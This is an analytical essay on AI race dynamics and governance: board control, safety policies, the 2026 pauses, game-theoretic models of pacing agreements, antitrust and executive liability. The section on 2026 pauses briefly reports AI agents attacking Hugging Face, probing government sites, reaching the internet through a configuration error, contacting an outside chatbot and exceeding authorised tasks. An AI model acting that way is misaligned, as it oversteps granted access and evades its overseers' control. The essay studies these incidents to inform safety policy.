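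That requirement could make approval of a risky model much less likely. If each person or body had a 60 per cent chance of approving the model and judged independently, the chance that all would approve it would be 36 per cent with two approvers and 13 per cent with four. But these four would not judge independently, because Amodei sits on the board, the Trust elects most of the other directors, and everyone reads the same internal report. Executives who wanted to avoid the extra votes would also have a reason to argue that the model was safe in itself.

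The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's company and can remove them. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own rules would permit it. This is a more direct power than Anthropic's Trust has. But when the arrangement began, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so a long delay could cost it money.

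An AI company can stop a single training run without a board meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI brought in tools that alert its safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI later built a central system called Control Room. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that the system can stop a model within 35 seconds, and that if it breaks down, models can't run until engineers restore it. Stopping by default resembles requiring unanimous agreement to release a model, since a failure anywhere holds the model back, but executives still decide when to start again.

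### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and stated that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. Three of the four were outsiders with no shares in the company, and investors could not vote to overturn the decision.

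Investors pressed for Altman's return anyway. On 20 November, Microsoft, which was OpenAI's biggest investor and also sold its own AI products, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

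Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI believable, because it removed much of the risk. An employee who left alone would have lost colleagues, computing power and possibly a large sum of money, since investors had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Like a developer in the stag hunt, each employee was safer leaving if the others left too.

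This suggests another way rivals can affect safety. If OpenAI had been the only project of its kind, its staff would have had nowhere comparable to go, and the board could have held out for longer. A board whose company has rivals has to worry that if it decides to slow down, its staff will leave and continue the work at a company that hasn't slowed down.

However, no one has shown that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, they removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said later that year that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts could both be true if the directors lost trust in Altman partly because of what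 he told them about safety.

The directors also gave staff almost no warning and very little explanation. A board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept more of its employees. A letter from staff can't force out a founder who holds most of the votes, but employees can still leave.

Employees who can leave might also push a company towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He claims, from his own experience of hiring, that after a few of these conversations the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi generally likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will get them the job.

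### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barred the company from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, since the first version of the policy in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That promise did not depend on what other companies did, and Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

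The policy now contains promises for three situations. The wording below summarises the version of July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
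| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises don't apply until a model is "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is dramatically speeding up AI progress, which Anthropic defines as roughly a doubling of the usual rate. That point may be near. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that AI assistance was making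 Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

The promises don't cover the most dangerous situation in race models, in which a careless rival is close behind. For cases outside the promises, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows. If each of four competitors independently has an 80 per cent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four are is only 41 per cent.

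Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It concedes that this had not yet happened. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the US government had been slow to act on safety. It also doubted that a single company could meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers "currently not possible".

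Critics say the change removed the only rule that could have stopped a release. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the company's reasoning about rivals but objects that Anthropic replaced that rule with documents and goals that it grades itself. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out in time.

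Game theory gives some support to each side. In the game between developers A and B, a company that is careful whatever its rival does gets 0 if the rival goes fast. *Beyond the Group Mind* also reviews experiments suggesting that groups are especially inclined to exploit an opponent who always cooperates. A company that matches its rivals is harder to exploit. But if two companies each wait for proof that the other is being careful, both can go fast without breaking their promises. Matching leads to caution only if one company is careful first and the others can see that it is.

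The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a rival has released such a system. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may not last.

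If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on an invented scale and a rival's rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still meet the last condition, because its safeguards would be more protective than the rival's. This would add no danger if only the riskiest system mattered, as in Polborn's 2025 model. Otherwise it could add a lot, and OpenAI's requirement to assess the overall risk should then prevent the change. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, when it has a commercial reason to approve the change.

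Google and Meta have looser versions of the same idea. Google stated in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under its own 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it could treat its model as less of a problem if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

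### What the companies held back in 2026

Despite these clauses, several companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

| Company and date | What it held back | What had just happened | Known length or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training, including its largest planned run | Its AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest run |
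| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests | Several weeks, and a halt to new product features |
| Meta, by September | A Muse model | The company had concerns about safety and security | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had contacted an outside chatbot | About a week |
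| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had gone beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

OpenAI first paused some of its training after an autonomous cyberattack (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). It also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). A second pause came within three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had probed government websites, while The Insider links it to a model that used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI also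 decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

As part of its summer pause, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers from commercial work to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At Meta, Zuckerberg himself disclosed that the company had delayed its Muse AI launch over safety concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

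It is often unclear who made these decisions. Public accounts describe OpenAI's pauses as company decisions and don't specify whether Altman, the board or the Foundation's committee had the final say. Amodei writes that "we" decided to delay Anthropic's next model, but doesn't say whether the directors or trustees voted. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so probably no one there could have imposed a long delay against his wishes, but he may have followed his staff's advice.

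In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data, until January at the earliest. This is the best test of restraint without an immediate crisis, because Amodei says the delay did not follow any incident. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead by pausing for six weeks while its rivals continued.

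The actual loss was probably smaller. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that new Anthropic products came out on 9 November, and that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but there is little sign that they objected to it.

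Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and one of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. However, Anthropic had already told prospective investors, in documents from October, that it was delaying the work by more than a month, and a false statement there could have led to legal trouble. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the schedule probably did change.

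Anthropic's other new rule was more modest. According to Tech Trenches, its researchers must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make its successors more capable, though they can use it for safety and security work immediately. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Race models would also predict the difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors.

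An earlier act of restraint may have been a greater sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company can evidently be cautious without a binding rule, though it may be less likely to hold back a model again when it has no lead.

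### Control and caution

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with a foundation or a trust above them, announced most of the delays. The other three, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, have no such body, and founders hold most of the votes in each company or its parent. Meta delayed a model, while Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable pause in 2026. Five companies are far too few to show that concentrated control goes with less caution, though the pattern might suggest it.

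If control made no difference and three of the five companies delayed something for unrelated reasons, both OpenAI and Anthropic would be among them 30 per cent of the time, because three of the ten possible sets of three include both. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed anything, the probability would have been 10 per cent. That is the lowest probability that any pattern of delays among these five companies could produce, and it is still above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

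Other differences between the companies also affect how often they pause. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most capable models and had disclosed serious incidents, which gave them more reason to stop. Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than its governance does, because the Foundation had the same powers in June, when OpenAI was not pausing, as in August, when it was. A company that reports its pauses may also look more careful than one that pauses without reporting it.

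The founders' special share can't have caused Anthropic's long voluntary delay. Anthropic had disclosed the delay by 26 October 2026, and the founders did not receive the share until the stock sale in November. Someone who looked only at the end of the year would see the delay alongside seven founders with a majority of the shareholder votes, and could easily credit the wrong cause.

The cases don't settle the comparison between a board and a lone founder either. Adams and colleagues found that companies with powerful chief executives had more variable results, so we would expect AI companies with a dominant founder to include both unusually careful and unusually reckless ones. With only two or three such companies, their average level of caution could fall almost anywhere.

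Records of the delays that companies considered and rejected would be more useful than a list of the ones they announced. Suppose one company's safety staff ask for ten delays and get two, while another's ask for two and get both. The companies look equally cautious from outside, although the first refused eight requests. If companies kept such records, including who asked for each delay and who refused it, researchers could also compare a company's decisions before and after a change in who controls it.

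## Agreements between developers, and rivalry between coalitions

A company that slows down alone to work on safety gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. If they agree to slow down too, it can do the same safety work without losing its place. The members of an agreement can limit everyone's speed, vote on risky releases so that a single optimistic member can't release a model alone, and threaten to resume racing if anyone cheats.

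A speed limit can help even if one developer refuses to join. In the worked example of a race, five developers who don't mind losing to each other (L = 0, with D = 1) each put 29 per cent of their resources into speed. If four of them agreed to put in only 10 per cent, the fifth would do best to cut its share to about 22 per cent.

| | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each of the four | Payoff to the fifth |
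|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 29% | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Four limit speed to 10% | 14% | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| All five limit speed to 10% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The partial agreement halves the danger and leaves all five better off. But the fifth developer would lose by joining, so each developer would prefer to stay out while the other four sign. A full agreement is also fragile, because a member that secretly raised its share to 22 per cent would increase its payoff from 0.08 to 0.13.

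### When two firms can hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines whether the fear of restarting a race can keep firms from cheating without government intervention. In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed, g, below full speed.

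A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. During that time it can happen at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A pause does not remove this danger immediately, because the leader stays above the threshold until safety catches up. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

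Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are relative to the threshold and each other. Firms with equal capabilities race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because during a long wait they would lose growth and still be exposed to disaster. When one firm is behind, it races, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it catch up.

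Two firms moving along the threshold are both tempted to speed up. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ the rate of disaster that racing brings. (If the danger changes during the race, λ is the constant rate that would make racing equally costly.) When both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this difference, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because either does better by racing.

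If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, both pacing and racing are equilibria:

(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α

In one of the paper's numerical cases, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. If both firms pace, each expects future profits worth 0.400 times its current rate of profit. If both race, each expects 0.345. A leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, then races again, expects 0.340. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down first. An agreement could help just by convincing each firm that the other will slow down too.

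### Why hidden progress makes cheating pay

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, before a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that cheats can race throughout the lag while its rival keeps to the agreed speed, g. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the cheating firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't close.

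The table applies their formula to the same numbers, with the danger fixed at 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.400 regardless of the lag.

| Lag before the rival notices | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.50 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1.00 | 0.410 |

Cooperation can therefore last only if the detection lag is no longer than about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary and the numbers are not estimates for real companies, so only the existence of a limit matters. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, slower detection makes cheating more profitable. Outside evaluators who see a company's internal models could shorten the lag. But racing remains a possible equilibrium whatever the lag, so openness makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

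The lag matters only in this middle range. If the danger is below the lower limit, pacing cannot be sustained however short the lag is, and if the danger is above the upper limit, pacing can be sustained with any lag.

The model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so it leaves out an important benefit of a pause. If firms used the pause to move staff to safety work, g would rise and cooperation would become easier. Automated research could have the opposite effect if it sped up capabilities more than safety. If safety moved at only a twentieth of full speed, the lower limit would rise to 0.95, and firms facing a danger of 0.9 could no longer sustain an agreement.

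### From an open letter to a plan

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The number of signatories grew from 1,171 in an early version to 1,386, and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

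John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge could be valuable in the middle range of the model, where each firm slows down only if it expects the other to, even though the signatures don't bind any company.

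Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. But he argued that an extra year or two of safety research now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

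His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. Within hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the proposal.

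Altman, Brockman and Amodei may not have had the same limits in mind. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. On the same day, Amodei proposed a waiting period before companies use a much more capable model to improve its successor. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants regulators to be able to extend that period and to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities. A cap on intelligence would stop the leader first, while a waiting period would slow every company at each large advance. Companies can't enforce an agreement until they settle which kind of limit to use.

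By early December 2026, the companies had paused separately and signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, but they do not appear to have announced a joint limit on speed.

### Checking, suing and sharing the cost

Agreements are hard to verify because so much AI progress is invisible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the AI race with earlier arms races and argues that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

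Mistaken accusations could also destroy an agreement. Suppose five developers all keep their promises, but each has a 2 per cent chance every month of looking as if it has cheated. If the others race after the first suspicion, the agreement has about a 70 per cent chance of collapsing within a year. A milder punishment, or an inspection before any punishment, would make the agreement last longer but also give a real cheat more time.

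Antitrust law makes it risky for developers even to negotiate a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, could apply because a court might see a slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public support for pacing amounts to an illegal agreement.

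Lawyers disagree about whether a waiver is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as something needing special protection. Special protection may be unnecessary if courts can already tell genuine, narrow safety measures from collusion, but the measures that would slow the race most, such as agreed release dates, also look most like collusion. A Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty discourages safety cooperation, and quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same.

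Critics suspect the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules Amodei favours. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive offered to help set the pace.

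These objections could be right even if an agreement made catastrophe less likely. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors mean a slower and safer race, regardless of why companies keep others out. But customers with fewer alternatives have less power to demand safe products, as Askell and colleagues warned. An agreement would avoid some of this harm if it limited only dangerous capabilities and left companies free to compete on price and enter the market.

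Developers also have to decide who gives up more. If all of them slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead and the others lose their chance to catch up. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader often waits for the follower and so gives up its lead.

Investors may resist either plan. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their company among the legal risks of pacing, and Anthropic gained many new shareholders when it raised $81.3 billion in November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety, impatience can make pacing harder to sustain because impatient firms care less about the later, more dangerous part of a race. Investors who want quick returns could have the same effect. But shareholders would also lose from a disaster, and the firms in the model pace only to protect their own profits.

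A law could solve both the holdout and antitrust problems, because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate and spare the rest from making a private deal. The US government has not moved far in that direction. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that lawmakers and regulators have questioned the antitrust waiver. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and announced deadlines for auditors and internal controls. None of those deadlines limits how fast a company may develop AI.

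### A coalition can be a competitor too

Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. He also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If his plan worked, American companies would stop racing one another but might still see themselves as one side in a race with China.

The worked example shows how this could raise the chance of disaster. Five developers with L = 0 create a 29 per cent chance. If they formed two equal coalitions that each acted as one developer, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. But if each coalition considered the other's success as bad as a disaster (L = 1), the chance would rise to 33 per cent. The benefit of fewer competitors disappears once L reaches 0.6. An American coalition and a Chinese one would not be equal, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

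Experiments on groups give some reason to expect L to rise. People competed more when everyone on their side would gain or lose together, and contributed more to their group when it had a rival. Representatives who had to answer to their own side also made fewer concessions in negotiations, which could matter if one person had to bargain with China for a whole coalition.

A coalition that can penalise a company for going too fast could also penalise it for falling behind China. In the contest that Abbink and colleagues studied, groups spent even more on beating their rivals when members could punish one another.

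Other experiments suggest that uniting could reduce the competition. Two-person teams that agreed on a single bid spent less on a contest than individuals did, and Gong and colleagues found groups more willing than individuals to pay for protection against uncertain losses. The effect may depend largely on whether the coalition negotiates one limit on the pace of development for all its members or lets each company set its own pace.

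National rivalry involves armies, political systems and a long history, so it could produce much more hostility than a contest between small groups of students. But governments also have diplomats and experience with arms control. The experiments make a sharper contest between coalitions plausible, but they don't show that it would happen.

### Would a state pause out of self-interest?

The usual argument against American restraint is that China would take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

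*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this argument and responds that a moratorium could serve each state's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The outcome depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

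A simplified version with two equal states shows the reasoning. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C, and suppose that a state racing against a paused rival wins 80 per cent of the time. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that breaks the moratorium expects

0.8 × 0.85 − 0.8 × 0.15 × C = 0.68 − 0.12C

so it prefers to keep the moratorium if C is above 1.5. If the rival races, pausing gives 0.2 − 0.12C and racing gives 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing alone is therefore better only if C is above 7.5. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0.

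| Stable outcome | Safe defeat worth 0 | Safe defeat worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.5 | C below 0.75 |
| Both race or both pause | C from 1.5 to 7.5 | C from 0.75 to 4.95 |
| Both pause | C above 7.5 | C above 4.95 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They add a fourth, Subversion, for states with unequal capabilities. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Critics of American restraint fear this situation, and it shows that the threat of a severe catastrophe does not always persuade both sides to pause.

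The case for a moratorium also depends heavily on the assumed risk. If racing had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 15 per cent, the first threshold in the simplified version would rise from 1.5 to 6.5 and the second from 7.5 to 27.5. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of researchers and acknowledge that it is very uncertain. They also cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but these aren't evidence of how governments weigh that danger against losing to a rival. They concede that the opportunity for a moratorium currently appears limited. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of the seven researchers have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

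Rendall and colleagues' case for restraint depends less on a single number. They argue that the United States might lose a race, that the race could start a war by making each side fear a sudden shift in power, and that humanity could lose control of the winning system. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to get there first might provoke it into racing. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, the moratorium paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so this paper's support for the moratorium model is not fully independent.

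China's intentions matter most in the Trust situation. With C at 3 and a safe defeat worth 0, a state in the simplified version should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 43 per cent likely to pause too. An American official who accepted Rendall and colleagues' view of China might put the chance above 43 per cent, while one who gave more weight to Alibaba's plans might put it below. The two would then choose opposite policies, even if they agreed about how dangerous superintelligence is.

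## Making executives answer to outsiders

AI executives usually answer to people with a stake in the race. Directors and investors want the company to do well, and the company's partners in any agreement are also its competitors. Outside accountability requires executives to answer to people outside the company, such as regulators, auditors, courts or those harmed. These outsiders may care more about preventing an accident than about which company comes first.

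| Route | Who judges | What they can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An outside firm, which the company usually chooses and pays | Internal records, and sometimes the models | A critical report, and a fine if the company has broken a law |
| Signed certification | A regulator or court | The signed statement, and any later evidence that it was false | A fine or prison for the person who signed |
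| Personal liability | A regulator or court | Evidence that investigators collect after something goes wrong | The loss of the person's own money or job |
| Legislative questioning | Elected politicians and the watching public | What the witness tells them and what others have revealed | Embarrassment, and perhaps a new law |
| Protected disclosure by staff | A regulator, or the company's own directors | What an employee has seen from inside | An investigation, and penalties if the company retaliates |

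### A penalty that rivals don't share

In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, a worse disaster deterred nobody, because a player that held back would suffer from its rival's disaster anyway. A penalty that falls only on whoever deployed the unsafe system doesn't cancel out in this way. If that player has to pay F, deploying is better than letting the rival go first only when

qV − (1−q)F > I

With q at 0.5 and I at 1, a player deploys only if V exceeds 2 + F. A penalty of 8 therefore raises the threshold from 2 to 10, however bad the disaster is. But the player must be able to pay, and a court must still exist to collect the money, so the penalty works better for ordinary accidents than for the worst ones.

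It also matters whether the company or the executive pays. Suppose skipping a safety test would earn a company $20 million, with a 10 per cent chance that anyone finds out. A fine on the company would have to exceed $200 million to make this unprofitable. A hired chief executive whose pay rose by 1 per cent of the gain would get $200,000, so a personal penalty of just over $2 million would be enough to deter them. A founder with 40 per cent of the shares would gain $8 million, so the personal penalty would have to exceed $80 million. Neither personal penalty would deter an executive whose company or insurer paid it.

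### Bankers with less to lose

Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century banking. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when a bank's failure could cost its managers their own money. Traditionally, a married manager's creditors could take his wife's property as well, but states passed laws that protected it for couples who married later. Managers of similar banks could therefore have quite different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

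Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if reduced liability was the cause.

A hypothetical loan shows why a smaller liability could matter. It has an 80 per cent chance of earning the banker 4 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 30. If he and his wife have 10 each and creditors can take all of it, he expects to lose 0.8 on average, so he refuses. If creditors can't touch her 10, he expects to gain 1.2 and makes the loan. The bank's creditors bear the losses he doesn't cover, and when those are included the loan loses 2.8 on average.

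Bankers who married after a law may have differed from those who married before it in ways besides their liability. Still, comparing people in the same trade, region and period gives better evidence than comparing cautious companies with reckless ones. Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment in the surrounding area, so full liability probably hadn't made bankers so cautious that they withheld much useful lending.

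The bankers' example applies imperfectly to AI. An executive with $50 million can lose no more than that, whether an accident costs the public $1 billion or $1 trillion. The bankers also answered for results, whereas modern rules more often require executives to follow a reasonable process.

### The chief executive's signature

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

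Two early studies disagreed about whether investors valued such signatures. Both examined a similar order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, issued to large companies shortly before the act. Beverly Hirtle (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the shares of 42 bank holding companies rose by 0.3 to 0.6 per cent more than market movements would explain when their executives certified. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found no significant reaction across a wider range of companies. Banks' loans are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from a bank's sworn statement than from a manufacturer's. Outsiders have even more difficulty inspecting an AI company's unreleased models.

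Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined companies' behaviour rather than share prices, which only reflect what investors believed. They found that companies changed how they manipulated their profits. Manipulation through accounting estimates grew until 2002 and then fell. Companies instead made more use of real business decisions to improve their figures, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Auditors can object to a false estimate more easily than to a badly timed discount. The act changed much else at the same time, so neither shift can be attributed to the signature alone.

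An executive who had to certify that a model passed certain tests might respond similarly. The company could stop misreporting those results but take more risks in areas the tests didn't cover.

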